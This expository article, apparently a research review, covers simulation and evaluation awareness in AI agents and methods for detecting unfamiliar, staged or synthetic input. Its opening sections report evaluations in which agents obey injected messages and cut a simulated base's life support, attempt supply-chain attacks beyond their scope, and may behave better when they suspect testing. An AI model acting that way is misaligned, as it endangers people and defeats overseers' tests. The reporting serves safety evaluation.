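Simulation awareness is a model's stated or internal judgement that its surroundings are simulated. Researchers usually measure it by searching what the model writes, and the result depends on which text they search. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026), agents ran the life-support system of a simulated lunar base while reading data that contained messages meant to persuade them to switch it off. In early versions, the agents noticed timestamps that counted up from zero, placeholder names for the crew, and a clock that stood still between readings. After Habdank corrected these faults, the agents stopped describing the base as a simulation in their written reports.

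Before any hostile message arrived, Grok 4.7 used a word such as "simulation" in its recorded reasoning in 54 of 72 episodes, compared with 11 of 140 for the older Grok 4.6. Anyone who read only the reports would have concluded that the corrections had worked. Counting words is crude, as Habdank acknowledges, because a model may use such a word when it is thinking of the base as something it can calculate, or may recognise a simulation without using the word.

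Referring to a simulation also did not make the models behave more safely. When the hostile messages came through a channel that Grok 4.7 was instructed to trust, it cut life support in all six episodes, after first referring to a simulation in five of them. When the same messages came from a peer with no authority, it again referred to a simulation in five of six episodes but never cut life support.

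AISI also ran a larger test of 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the intended route had already failed. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used it on OpenAI models in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, and Järviniemi and colleagues later extended it to eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table gives the later results. The middle column shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider's project, and the last column shows how often the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

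| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Called tool results fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The two models that attacked most often have very different values in the last column, so such statements do not predict attacks across models. They may still matter within a single model. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes cited the simulation as its reason for attacking, and they think simulation awareness may have caused some of its attacks. But Astra also described the same targets as real at some points and simulated at others. In one case it called a 64-character string synthetic because it wrongly believed the string had only 63 characters.

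In the lunar base, by contrast, Astra used a simulation word in only 1 of 33 episodes. The two studies counted different things in different settings, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

A model that thinks nothing around it is real may behave worse than it would in use, but one with evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is being tested, may behave better if it suspects the test is of its conduct. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 reflects better conduct or better recognition of tests.

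### What simulated replications can show

Anthropic also recreated the situation behind its incidents in a simulator. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model described something as fake before it took the harmful action. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but took the people it dealt with for bots or actors.

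In a replication, however, a model that calls its surroundings simulated is correct. What the operator of a real system needs to know is how often the model would do harm there. For a model that does harm only after declaring its surroundings simulated, this is

p(harm | real) = p(declares simulated | real) × p(harm | declares simulated, real)

Suppose two models do harm only when they believe they are in a simulation, and each does harm in 30% of simulated runs. If the first never mistakes a real system for a simulation, it will do no harm on real systems. If the second cannot tell them apart, it will do harm in 30% of runs on real systems too. Repeating the simulated runs would not distinguish the models, because the result would be the same for both.

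Researchers can estimate the first factor on the right without risk by giving a model recorded evidence from real systems. Anthropic did this when it replayed the research model's deliberations about whether its internet connection was real. The model reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of the replays. The situation was unusual because the prompt had misinformed the model and its target had vanished. For more ordinary work, Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Some of that traffic may have involved actual test environments, so the rate of mistakes may be lower.

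Replications give firmer evidence on whether a model respects limits, because an instruction to leave a system alone applies whether or not the system is real. Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten exercises that had most often led Astra to attack. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The added sentence gave Astra no information about whether the systems were real, so doubts about that cannot have been the only cause of the earlier attacks. The four remaining attacks broke an explicit rule, and would have broken it even if Astra had correctly identified every system as simulated.

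## Detecting unfamiliar, staged or synthetic input

The agents in these incidents had to work out for themselves whether their surroundings were real, and some got it wrong. Engineers can also give a system a separate detector that alerts a person or switches the system to a safe setting when something is wrong with the input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. A status detector estimates whether the input is real or depicted (its scene status).

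An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags input that differs from the training data, whether or not it is staged. If a town's fight alarm was trained only on films, a perfect OOD detector would pass every film scene and flag every clip from the street cameras, including both real fights and rehearsals. Its warnings would be correct, but they would not help anyone tell a fight from a rehearsal. If the alarm was trained on both films and street footage, the detector would flag neither.

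Goodge et al. (2025), in *SODA*, studied a case in which computer-made objects were the familiar data and real objects were unfamiliar. They used point clouds, which describe an object by the positions of points on its surface. Classification accuracy fell from 94.27% on the computer-made objects to 73.83% on real objects from the same classes. The shift to real objects also made it harder to detect objects from new classes.

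Most OOD research does not try to detect a change of status. Under the usual convention, which *COOkeD* (2025) sets out, a detector should flag classes absent from the training data. A familiar class in a new style counts as in-distribution, because the classifier should still handle it. A detector attached to a classifier of cat photographs should therefore let a cartoon cat pass. A staged fight would also pass, because it still belongs to the class "fight".

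### Scores from the network's outputs

The simplest detectors use numbers that a trained classifier already produces. For each input x, a network with K classes computes K numbers called logits, f₁ to f_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(y = k | x) = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class. If it falls below a threshold, the detector flags the input as unfamiliar. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this score as a baseline for later methods, but describes softmax probabilities as a misleading measure of confidence when viewed in isolation.

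Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps information the softmax function discards:

E(x) = −T log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / T)

The temperature T is a constant, here set to 1. A high energy indicates an unfamiliar input, so the detector flags x when −E(x) is at or below a threshold τ.

Suppose a network with three classes gives one clip the logits (5, 1, 0). The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 152.1. The largest probability is 148.4/152.1, or 0.976, and the energy is −log 152.1, or −5.02. A second clip gets the logits (2, −2, −3).

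| Logits | Sum of exponentials | Largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 152.1 | 0.976 | −5.02 |
| (2, −2, −3) | 7.57 | 0.976 | −2.02 |

Each of the second clip's logits is 3 lower than the first's. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so both clips get the same probabilities, but the second clip's energy is exactly 3 higher. With τ = 3, the energy detector passes the first clip and flags the second, but no threshold on the softmax probability could separate them. In a similar real example from Liu and colleagues, their network gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and an unfamiliar picture of a house number 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

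"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so that energy follows the density of the training data. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding a constant to all the logits for an input changes its energy but not these probabilities, so two networks could have the same loss and quite different energies. Logits are often larger for familiar inputs, but ordinary training does not guarantee it.

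The results are correspondingly mixed. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, known as FPR95. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Liu and colleagues reduced this share from 51.0% with softmax to 33.0% with energy. Five years later, in *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared the scores on 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and found no average advantage for energy, which let through 53.0% of unfamiliar inputs compared with 52.7% for softmax.

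### Distance from the training examples

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the numbers in the last layer before the logits. Write φ(x) for the list of features of input x. The engineer first averages the features of the training examples in each class c to get a mean μ_c. The next step is to compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around these means and how they vary together. All classes share one Σ. The distance from a new input to a class is

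d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the score is the negative of the smallest distance to any class. The detector flags the input if the score is too low.

Dividing by Σ makes the distance depend on direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. One input differs from the nearest class mean by 2 in the first feature only, and another by 2 in the second only. Their ordinary distances are equal, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2²/2² = 1 and 2²/0.5² = 16, because a difference of 2 is common in the first feature and very rare in the second.

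The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same spread for every class. Müller and Hein found that many networks depart from this, mainly because their feature vectors vary too much in length. In these networks, an input with a short vector got a small distance whether or not it was familiar. Images with little variation, such as plain black ones, often produce short vectors, so the detector accepted them as familiar. It might also miss a covered lens on a street camera for the same reason.

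They address this by first dividing each feature vector by its length. They tested one network on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, counting a failure whenever the detector accepted at least 10% of the images of one kind. The detector failed on ten kinds before the change and on none afterwards. Across the 44 networks, the average share of unfamiliar photographs accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The gain was largest for networks whose features had fitted the assumption worst. For one ResNet-50, a standard network design, the share fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Networks whose features already fitted the assumption gained little, and three of the 44 did slightly worse.

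### What these scores cannot see

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach because its scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance scores measure whether the input has unusual features, and softmax or energy scores measure whether the network is unsure of the label.

One experiment trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It measured each detector's AUROC, which Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define as the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%, and the Mahalanobis detector reached 53.7% on the dogs because the network had never needed features that separate dogs from cats. By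 the same reasoning, a network trained to separate film fights from football matches need not represent the difference between a stage punch and a real one. If its features do not contain that difference, no score computed from them can recover it.

The richer features of larger networks improve detection only up to a point. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real OOD detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. On a hard set of new classes, the classifier still had more than 5% error, even with features from the largest network, which had learned from images collected across the internet. A more flexible classifier might do better, so this is not a strict limit. The best ordinary detector did much worse than the linear classifier. Much of the gap came from irrelevant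 features, and the features useful for detecting one unfamiliar collection were often the wrong ones for another.

Detectors that rely on a network's uncertainty about labels can reject familiar images and accept unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is unsure which label to give, and the detector treats them as unfamiliar. Detectors could hardly separate such photographs from new classes, with an AUROC of about 60%. Networks also label some unfamiliar images confidently. Across 14 networks, detectors using logit-based scores accepted an average of over 60% of unfamiliar inputs when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

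One proposed remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the network to give uncertain answers on a collection of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most tests with new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in a changed style. For an alarm trained on films, the loss would outweigh the gain, because street footage differs from films in style.

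### Near and distant inputs

Detection is usually much harder when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used collection of tests, therefore separates near sets, which differ from the training data only in their classes, from far sets, which also differ visibly in style. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that the meaning of the labels does not determine which sets are near. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) places NINCO and SSB-hard in the near group and cites the large difference in scores between the two groups to support the division.

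The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each of four scores accepted when 95% of familiar images passed. The results are from Müller and Hein's test of one network, ConvNeXtV2-B.

| Score | NINCO (near) | SSB-hard (near) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) | iNaturalist (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 41.4 | 60.1 | 47.4 | 24.6 | 8.7 |
| Energy | 30.1 | 47.8 | 39.5 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
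| Mahalanobis | 30.3 | 53.8 | 30.4 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Mahalanobis with normalised features | 22.4 | 46.9 | 26.5 | 7.8 | 1.3 |

Even the best of these scores accepted nearly half of the images in SSB-hard, but hardly any in iNaturalist. More recent methods show a similar difference. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a network trained on images and text, and had an AUROC of 84.16% on NINCO and 96.74% on Textures. *DUO* (2026), which uses an image generator as its detector, averaged 83.5% on pairs of similar collections of small photographs, compared with 79.4% for a rival method.

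Distant inputs are not always easier to detect, though. A picture that looks out of place to a person may still produce much the same outputs as a familiar one. *AOE* (2026) reports that the softmax score on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, reached an AUROC of 80.27% for near sets and 77.76% for far ones. In *CORE* (2026), softmax scored 68.0% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs, and 78.7% on the photographs of CIFAR-10. The image-and-text detector scored 99.97% on the digits.

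The ranking of detectors also depends on the network. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 89.47% for energy, 85.23% for softmax and 74.25% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score on distant ImageNet sets with a ResNet-50. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one in Müller and Hein's averages.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, studied this dependence by testing 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in their training. The type of unfamiliar input explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and training method explained another 21%. The type called synthetic consists of simple artificial images that probe weaknesses such as sensor failure, not generated scenes. Detection improved as the classifier became more accurate, up to the standard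 version's accuracy, then declined very slightly. A supplier who upgrades the alarm's network should therefore retest the detector, even if the alarm itself has improved.

The softmax score was particularly affected by the classifier's mistakes. It separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.72%, but from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of only 67.70%. A method called GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored about 89.7% in both cases.

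A mathematical example shows why one score is unlikely to work best on every dataset. Wang and Xiao consider a score that ranks input a as more familiar than input b, and a refined score that reverses only that pair. If every familiar input is a and every unfamiliar input is b, the original score has an AUROC of 100% and the refined one 0%. Real data are never this extreme, but in their experiments a refinement that helped on held-out validation data made detection worse on the target benchmarks.

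None of these benchmarks measures how well a detector identifies scene status, and some reward it for ignoring scene status. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes "full-spectrum" tests, in which familiar classes in new styles count as familiar. These tests use several image collections, including ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A detector that flagged a painting of a dog as different from a real dog would score lower.

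*Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (2026) comes closer to the town's situation because it uses video. In one test, the familiar data are clips from HMDB51, taken mostly from films, and the unfamiliar data include EPIC-Kitchens, which people recorded while working in their own kitchens. But the two collections also show different actions from different viewpoints, so a detector could separate them perfectly without responding to anything specific to acting.

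### Comparing training data with deployment data

Once its cameras are running, the town has unlabelled clips from the street, which the scores above do not use. Li and colleagues give a simple example of why such data matter. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs 1.5 and −1.5 are equally common in the familiar data, so a model of that data alone gives them the same score. But the density of unfamiliar inputs at x is exp(2x − 2) times that of familiar ones, which is about 2.7 at 1.5 and 0.007 at −1.5, so only 1.5 should raise suspicion.

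A classifier that tells film clips from street clips, like the one Ben-David and colleagues use to measure divergence, can estimate this ratio from examples. Engineers call it a domain classifier. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier gives the probability

p(street | x) = q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

where p and q are the densities of film and street clips. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that energy-based training with examples of unfamiliar data has an optimum equivalent to that of such a classifier. The two approaches thus have more in common than their names suggest.

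*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes how to turn a domain classifier into a statistical test. The engineer splits each collection in half, trains the classifier on the first halves and measures its accuracy on the second. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a probability of 0.5.

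Suppose the classifier is right about 118 of 200 held-out clips, or 59%. Guessing would get 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1. The chance of guessing 118 or more correctly is about 0.7%, so the result is good evidence of a shift. With 20,000 clips, an accuracy of only 51% would be stronger evidence, because the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is about 0.2%. The test detects a difference between the distributions but doesn't measure its size, so a very small p-value may only mean that the town collected a lot of clips.

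The size of the shift would not show how much it harms the alarm's accuracy either. Street cameras often print the time in a corner of the picture. A domain classifier could use those digits to reach 100% accuracy, even if the alarm did not use them and worked as well as before. The classifier can also do no better than chance while the alarm gets every answer wrong, as in the earlier example of film fights and street rehearsals that look the same.

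Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether the difference between the two collections harms the alarm's accuracy. The engineer takes the clips that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the street, has people label them, and counts how many the alarm gets wrong. This concentrates the labelling where the collections differ most. The result does not estimate the alarm's overall error rate on street clips, because the selected clips are not typical. Real fights are also so rare that a few hundred clips would probably contain none, in which case the check would reveal only false alarms.

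In their experiments with digits and small photographs, the domain classifier was useful for describing a shift, but comparing the existing classifier's outputs on the two collections was the best way to detect one. For the town, this would mean checking whether the alarm's scores have the same distribution on street clips as on film clips. This takes little computation, but it would miss the change if rehearsals replaced real fights and got the same scores. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any method that reduces an input to a few numbers can hide a shift in this way.

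### Recognising a script

A status detector can work like a domain classifier that separates real scenes from depicted ones. It needs labelled examples of both, and it can rely on any shortcut that distinguishes them.

*Learning Spontaneity to Improve Emotion Recognition in Speech* (Mangalam and Guha, 2017) describes an early detector of scripted speech. They used the 151 conversations in the IEMOCAP dataset, about half scripted and the rest improvised, and summarised the sound of each utterance in 360 numbers. A support vector machine distinguished scripted from improvised speech with 80% accuracy from one utterance and 93% from ten in a row. The most useful measurements described the spectrum of the voice, and without them accuracy on ten utterances fell to 85.5%.

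These figures are higher than the 58.73% that human listeners achieved when comparing actors with radio recordings, but the tasks differ. Actors also performed the improvised speech in IEMOCAP for the recording. The detector learned to recognise scripted speech, and the experiment does not show that it could tell an actor from a frightened caller. Mangalam and Guha also do not say whether utterances from one conversation could appear in both the training and test data. If so, the detector might have recognised the conversation instead of the way of speaking.

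They then used the detector to choose between two emotion classifiers, one trained on scripted speech and one on improvised speech. Overall accuracy rose from 65.4% to 69.1%. Accuracy for anger rose from 69.2% to 80.2%, while accuracy for sadness fell from 76.9% to 73.3%. This suggests that estimating whether speech is scripted can help with another task. But part of the gain may come from extra context, because the script detector used ten utterances and the original emotion classifier used only one. A version that learned both tasks together from single utterances reached only 66.1%.

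### Generated images and video

Detectors of generated media usually look for traces left by the software that made it. An image generator may leave faint regular patterns when it enlarges a small internal image to full size, and a video generator may let details flicker from frame to frame. A network trained on camera footage and generated footage can learn these traces without understanding the scene. It can also learn irrelevant differences in how the training data was collected. If all the camera pictures were compressed and the generated ones were not, the network could score almost perfectly by detecting compression, and then classify a compressed fake as a photograph.

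Compression is a problem even for a detector that has learned genuine traces. Formats such as JPEG save space by storing fine detail less precisely, and many traces lie in that detail. Resizing a picture or filming it on a screen has a similar effect. A detector's accuracy on original files is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on pictures that have passed through several phones and websites.

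New generators are also difficult to detect because they may not leave the same traces as old ones. Li and colleagues showed a similar problem with ordinary objects. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and added a third class, "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, a detector trained on the output of last year's generators has seen only some kinds of generated material, and good results on those do not establish that it will recognise the output of next year's. Developers can measure how much worse it performs on new generators only by testing it on generators they left out of training.

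Even a perfect detector of generated video would not flag staged scenes such as a film stunt or a school play, because they are camera recordings. An imperfect one would also have the same base-rate problem as the fight alarm, since generated clips are presumably rare in a street feed.

### Watermarks and signed records

The maker of a generator can add a watermark to its output so that detectors don't have to rely on accidental traces. A watermark is a faint pattern, spread over an image or video, that software with the right key can read. Suppose it encodes 48 bits, and the detector reports a watermark when at least 40 of them match. Each bit of an unmarked image has a 50% chance of matching, so the detector would falsely report a watermark in about 1.7 of every million unmarked images.

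Compression can cause the detector to miss watermarks. It finds 95% of them if compression flips each bit with a probability of 10%, but only 12% if heavier compression flips a quarter of the bits. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed watermarks but also produce more false reports.

A detected watermark is strong evidence that an image or clip was generated, but a missing one is little evidence that it is real. Suppose half of all generated clips carry a watermark, and heavy compression leaves 12% of those watermarks readable. Then 94% of generated clips show no watermark, as do nearly all real clips, so its absence barely changes the odds. People who want to deceive can also choose a generator that adds no watermark.

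Signed provenance records, such as those defined by the industry standard C2PA, document where a file came from. A camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file, writes a statement of how it made or changed the file, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone later alters the file without adding a new signed entry, the fingerprint no longer matches.

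The signed record is normally stored in the file's metadata, which is easily lost. A website may discard it when compressing an upload, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. Many real pictures therefore have no signed record, and a system that rejected every unsigned picture would reject them. Watermarks and signed records can partly compensate for each other's weaknesses, since a watermark is part of the picture itself and may survive when the metadata does not.

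Even a valid signature is evidence only of a file's history. A camera that films a poster or a stage fight will sign the recording just as it would one of a real event. Depth or liveness checks would catch the poster but not the actors. If the town had its own cameras sign everything they record, it could detect generated video inserted into the feed, but the drama students' staged brawl in the main square would still have a valid signature.

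## Preventing the confusion in training, testing and deployment

A staged brawl can get past a good detector and carry a valid signature, so much of the protection has to come from how engineers train, test and run a system. Their methods sometimes conflict. Several popular ways of preparing an alarm trained on films to work on street footage also remove the information it would need to tell a rehearsal from a fight.

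### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation varies a simulator's appearance and physics at random, so that the real world falls within the range seen in training. The engineer proceeds as follows:

1. List the settings that may differ from reality, such as friction or the colour of the light, and give each a range.
2. Draw a random value for every setting and run the simulation.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its loss on that run, then return to step 2.
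4. From time to time, test the network at the edges of the ranges. Where it does well, widen the range and continue.

Steps 2 and 3 reduce the average loss E[L(θ, ξ)], where θ stands for the network's parameters and ξ for the settings drawn from the current ranges. OpenAI automated step 4 in 2019, when it trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Training began with a single fixed simulation. The software widened a range when the simulated hand did well at the edge of that range and narrowed it when the hand did badly there.

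Wider ranges can make a network overcautious. In the earlier braking example, the car needed 14.3 m to stop on the dry road and 25.9 m on the slippery road with delayed brakes. A network trained on both conditions that can't tell them apart has to start braking 25.9 m away every time. If the engineer adds ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, that distance grows to about 118 m, even on dry roads. A network with memory can do better, because it can infer the friction from how the car responds to the brakes.

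In *A general approach to bridge the reality-gap*, Lomnitz, Hampel-Arias and colleagues (2020) list further drawbacks: training takes longer, the task becomes harder than necessary, and every model must go through the process separately. They tried the reverse, training a network to convert distorted images back to the style that existing classifiers had trained on. The network learned from photographs that software had tilted, rescaled and recoloured at random. On such images, it raised the accuracy of one standard classifier, ResNet-50, from 67.6% to 71.3%, compared with 76.1% on the undistorted originals.

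They then printed photographs and took pictures of the prints with a phone. Accuracy rose only from 60.7% to 62.3% on 300 large prints, or about five pictures, and from 42.5% to 46.3% on 400 small ones. Lomnitz and colleagues blame part of the remaining loss on printing, and suggest adding random blur to the training distortions. Randomisation has the same weakness, because it protects only against differences that someone thought to include.

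More variety seems to help, as it did when researchers added two more synthetic datasets to the game frames. Some kinds may be unnecessary if the engineer also has unlabelled real images. Acuna and colleagues report that adapting a system to such images can make up for a simulator with few car models, a limited map or unrealistic camera effects.

Randomisation addresses missed events, such as failing to detect a real pedestrian who looks unlike the simulated ones. It does not stop a system from treating a depiction as real, and may make that error more likely. The test with printed photographs counted "dog" as the correct label for a picture of a printed dog. To avoid braking for posters, a car needs to detect paper texture and odd colours, which randomised training teaches a network to ignore.

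### Aligning film with street footage

Adversarial domain adaptation uses unlabelled recordings from the deployment setting. The network has three parts. An encoder turns each clip into a list of features, a label classifier predicts "fight" or "no fight" from them, and a domain classifier predicts whether the clip came from a film or the street. Milner and colleagues, who applied the method to emotional speech, write the objective as

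E = L_label − λ L_domain

where each L is an average loss and λ sets the weight of the second term. The encoder and the label classifier adjust their parameters to lower E. The domain classifier adjusts its own to raise E, which means getting better at recognising the source. The encoder therefore has to find features that reveal the label and hide the source.

Engineers place a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the corrections sent back through the network during training by a negative number, −λ, so that corrections that would have made the source easier to recognise make it harder. In the speech experiment, the best value of λ was only 0.007.

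The method can match the wrong classes. It doesn't require street fights to be matched with film fights, and because half of the film clips show fights, matching the two distributions puts half of the street clips among the film fights. The encoder might put clips of hugging couples and football crowds there while the error on film clips stays low.

One remedy is to make the class frequencies match first, as Acuna and colleagues did by changing where their simulator placed cars. They say the adversarial method cannot learn effectively in their setting without this step. A town's supplier cannot change how often real fights occur, but it can reweight the film clips. To match a rate of one fight in 10,000 clips, it would weight each film fight by 0.0002 and each calm clip by about 2 in the domain loss. This requires an estimate of the real rate, and it would leave the film fights with almost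 no influence on the alignment.

Acuna and colleagues add a second safeguard, pseudo-labels. The network labels a real image, and wherever its confidence passes 0.9, training treats that label as correct for a heavily distorted copy of the image. This helps the network keep classifying real cars as cars while its features change. But pseudo-labels also reinforce confident mistakes. If the alarm gives a rehearsal in the square a score of 0.95, training on pseudo-labels will push that score higher.

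Adversarial training is a poor choice for a system that should treat real and depicted events differently, such as one for a town that wants no alarms for actors. When all the depicted fights in the training data come from films and all the real ones from the street, a classifier that separates film from street is the closest thing the network has to a detector of whether a fight is real. Adversarial training removes the features that classifier could use, so it suits systems that should respond to real and depicted events alike.

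### Adding real recordings

Training on a few labelled real recordings as well as film avoids some of these problems. An engineer can train on film first and then on real clips (fine-tuning), or train on both together. Milner and colleagues compared these options on four collections of speech. They measured weighted accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

| Test collection | Trained on that collection only | All four mixed | All four, adversarial | Other three, then fine-tuned |
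|---|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE (acted) | 92.0% | 81.6% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| RAVDESS (acted) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| IEMOCAP (elicited) | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| MOSEI (natural) | 52.8% | 55.0% | 55.6% | 55.5% |

No method is best in every case. On natural speech the last three columns differ by at most 0.6 points, which is too little to choose between them. The choice may depend on convenience, since fine-tuning produced a separate network for each collection, while mixing produced one network for all four. A supplier with many customers might prefer the mixed version, and a town with one set of cameras might prefer the fine-tuned one.

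Natural speech made up 62% of the segments in the mixed training data, so these results are weak evidence of what a small amount of real data can do. The experiments with game frames are better evidence, because training on the game frames plus a third of the real street images worked as well as training on all the real images alone. Lomnitz and colleagues describe a similar result in robotics. A robot arm learned to grasp in simulation, with a network translating real camera images into the simulator's style. After fine-tuning on a small number of real grasps, it performed about as well as a system trained on more than 580,000 real grasps.

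If a supplier has 100 real clips and 10,000 film clips, the real ones contribute about 1% of the loss. Drawing half of every batch from the real clips gives the two sets equal weight, but the network then trains on each real clip 100 times as often as each film clip and may memorise the real ones.

Mixing can also create a new shortcut. Ordinary street footage is easy to collect and almost never shows a fight. If the supplier adds thousands of calm street clips to a collection of film fights, the network can score very well by learning to label anything from a street camera "no fight", and it will then miss real fights. Every source needs examples of both fights and non-fights. The supplier could hire stage fighters and film them with the town's own cameras. This removes the difference in cameras, but it means labelling staged fights as fights. The town would then have to accept an alarm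 at every rehearsal and use a list of permits to dismiss it.

### Source tags

Engineers can also keep fiction in the training data and label it with a source tag, a short marker at the start of a document or an extra input beside a clip that records where the material came from. With the tag s, a network can learn p(y | x, s), the probability of output y given input x and its source, instead of an average over sources. During deployment, the engineer sets the tag to the value for real material.

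The evidence on whether models use tags is mixed. Warnings on false documents mostly failed, whereas tags on thousands of varied claims and captions on rendered video had an effect. The warnings that failed never changed what the model had to predict. A model probably learns to use a tag only if the tag changes the correct prediction somewhere in the training data.

For the alarm, that means training the network on similar punches labelled 0 under the tag "film" and 1 under the tag "street", along with calm clips under both tags. The supplier can then test the network by changing only the tag on clips that were not used in training. If the score for a punch hardly changes, the tag has too little effect. If the score for two people chatting jumps when the tag changes to "street", the network is relying on the tag instead of the picture.

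Tags address the effect of fictional training data, but they do not help with scenes staged in front of the camera, because the drama students' rehearsal is tagged "street" like everything else. A wrong tag can also be worse than none, and the prompts that told Claude models they had no internet access worked somewhat like wrong tags.

### Testing on real events

Developers usually test a system on examples held back from its training collection, so a system trained on films is tested on films. They should first reserve real events for the test, even when these are so scarce that it is tempting to train on them. Thirty real fights are few, but if the alarm detects them all, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about one in ten similar fights. The supplier should not use those thirty clips to set the alarm's threshold, because the test would then no longer be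 independent.

A second safeguard is to split the data by source instead of by clip. Suppose 100 films supply 20 clips each, and a random fifth of the clips go into the test set. The chance that none of the other 19 clips from a test clip's film are in the training set is 0.2¹⁹, less than one in a trillion. A network can then do well on the test by recognising the actors or the film stock. Putting all the clips from each film on the same side of the split prevents this.

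Milner and colleagues split their data by speaker and kept five eNTERFACE speakers for testing. A model could still use the sentences as a shortcut, because all the eNTERFACE speakers said the same ones. A split has to separate clips by everything they might share, which for street footage includes the camera and the day of recording.

False alarms need a different test, since a rate that sounds small can still be far too high. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one quiet clip in 10,000 sets off the alarm, the supplier needs about 30,000 quiet clips without a false alarm. One camera produces that many five-second clips in under two days. But clips from two sunny days on one street are not independent, so the test should also cover rain, darkness and a market day. A figure such as "four false alarms per camera per day" is more useful to a buyer than an accuracy measured on equal numbers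 of fights and calm scenes.

Base rates also matter when interpreting tests of agents. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs. But an automated auditor had built those exercises to provoke such actions, and the company does not know how often similar conditions occur in use. If they occurred in one task in 10,000 and the 33% rate carried over, about 33 tasks in a million would involve a severely harmful action. The 33% figure is useful for comparing models but does not predict how often customers will see the behaviour.

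Before relying on the alarm, the town can run it silently. The software processes the live camera footage and records its decisions, but nobody is sent out. Staff who review the alarms will find the false ones and the conditions that cause them. Missed fights are harder to find because a reviewer would have to watch about 10,000 clips with no alarm to see one. The town could instead use police and ambulance records to find footage of reported fights, then check whether the alarm would have gone off. Unreported fights would still be missing from the count.

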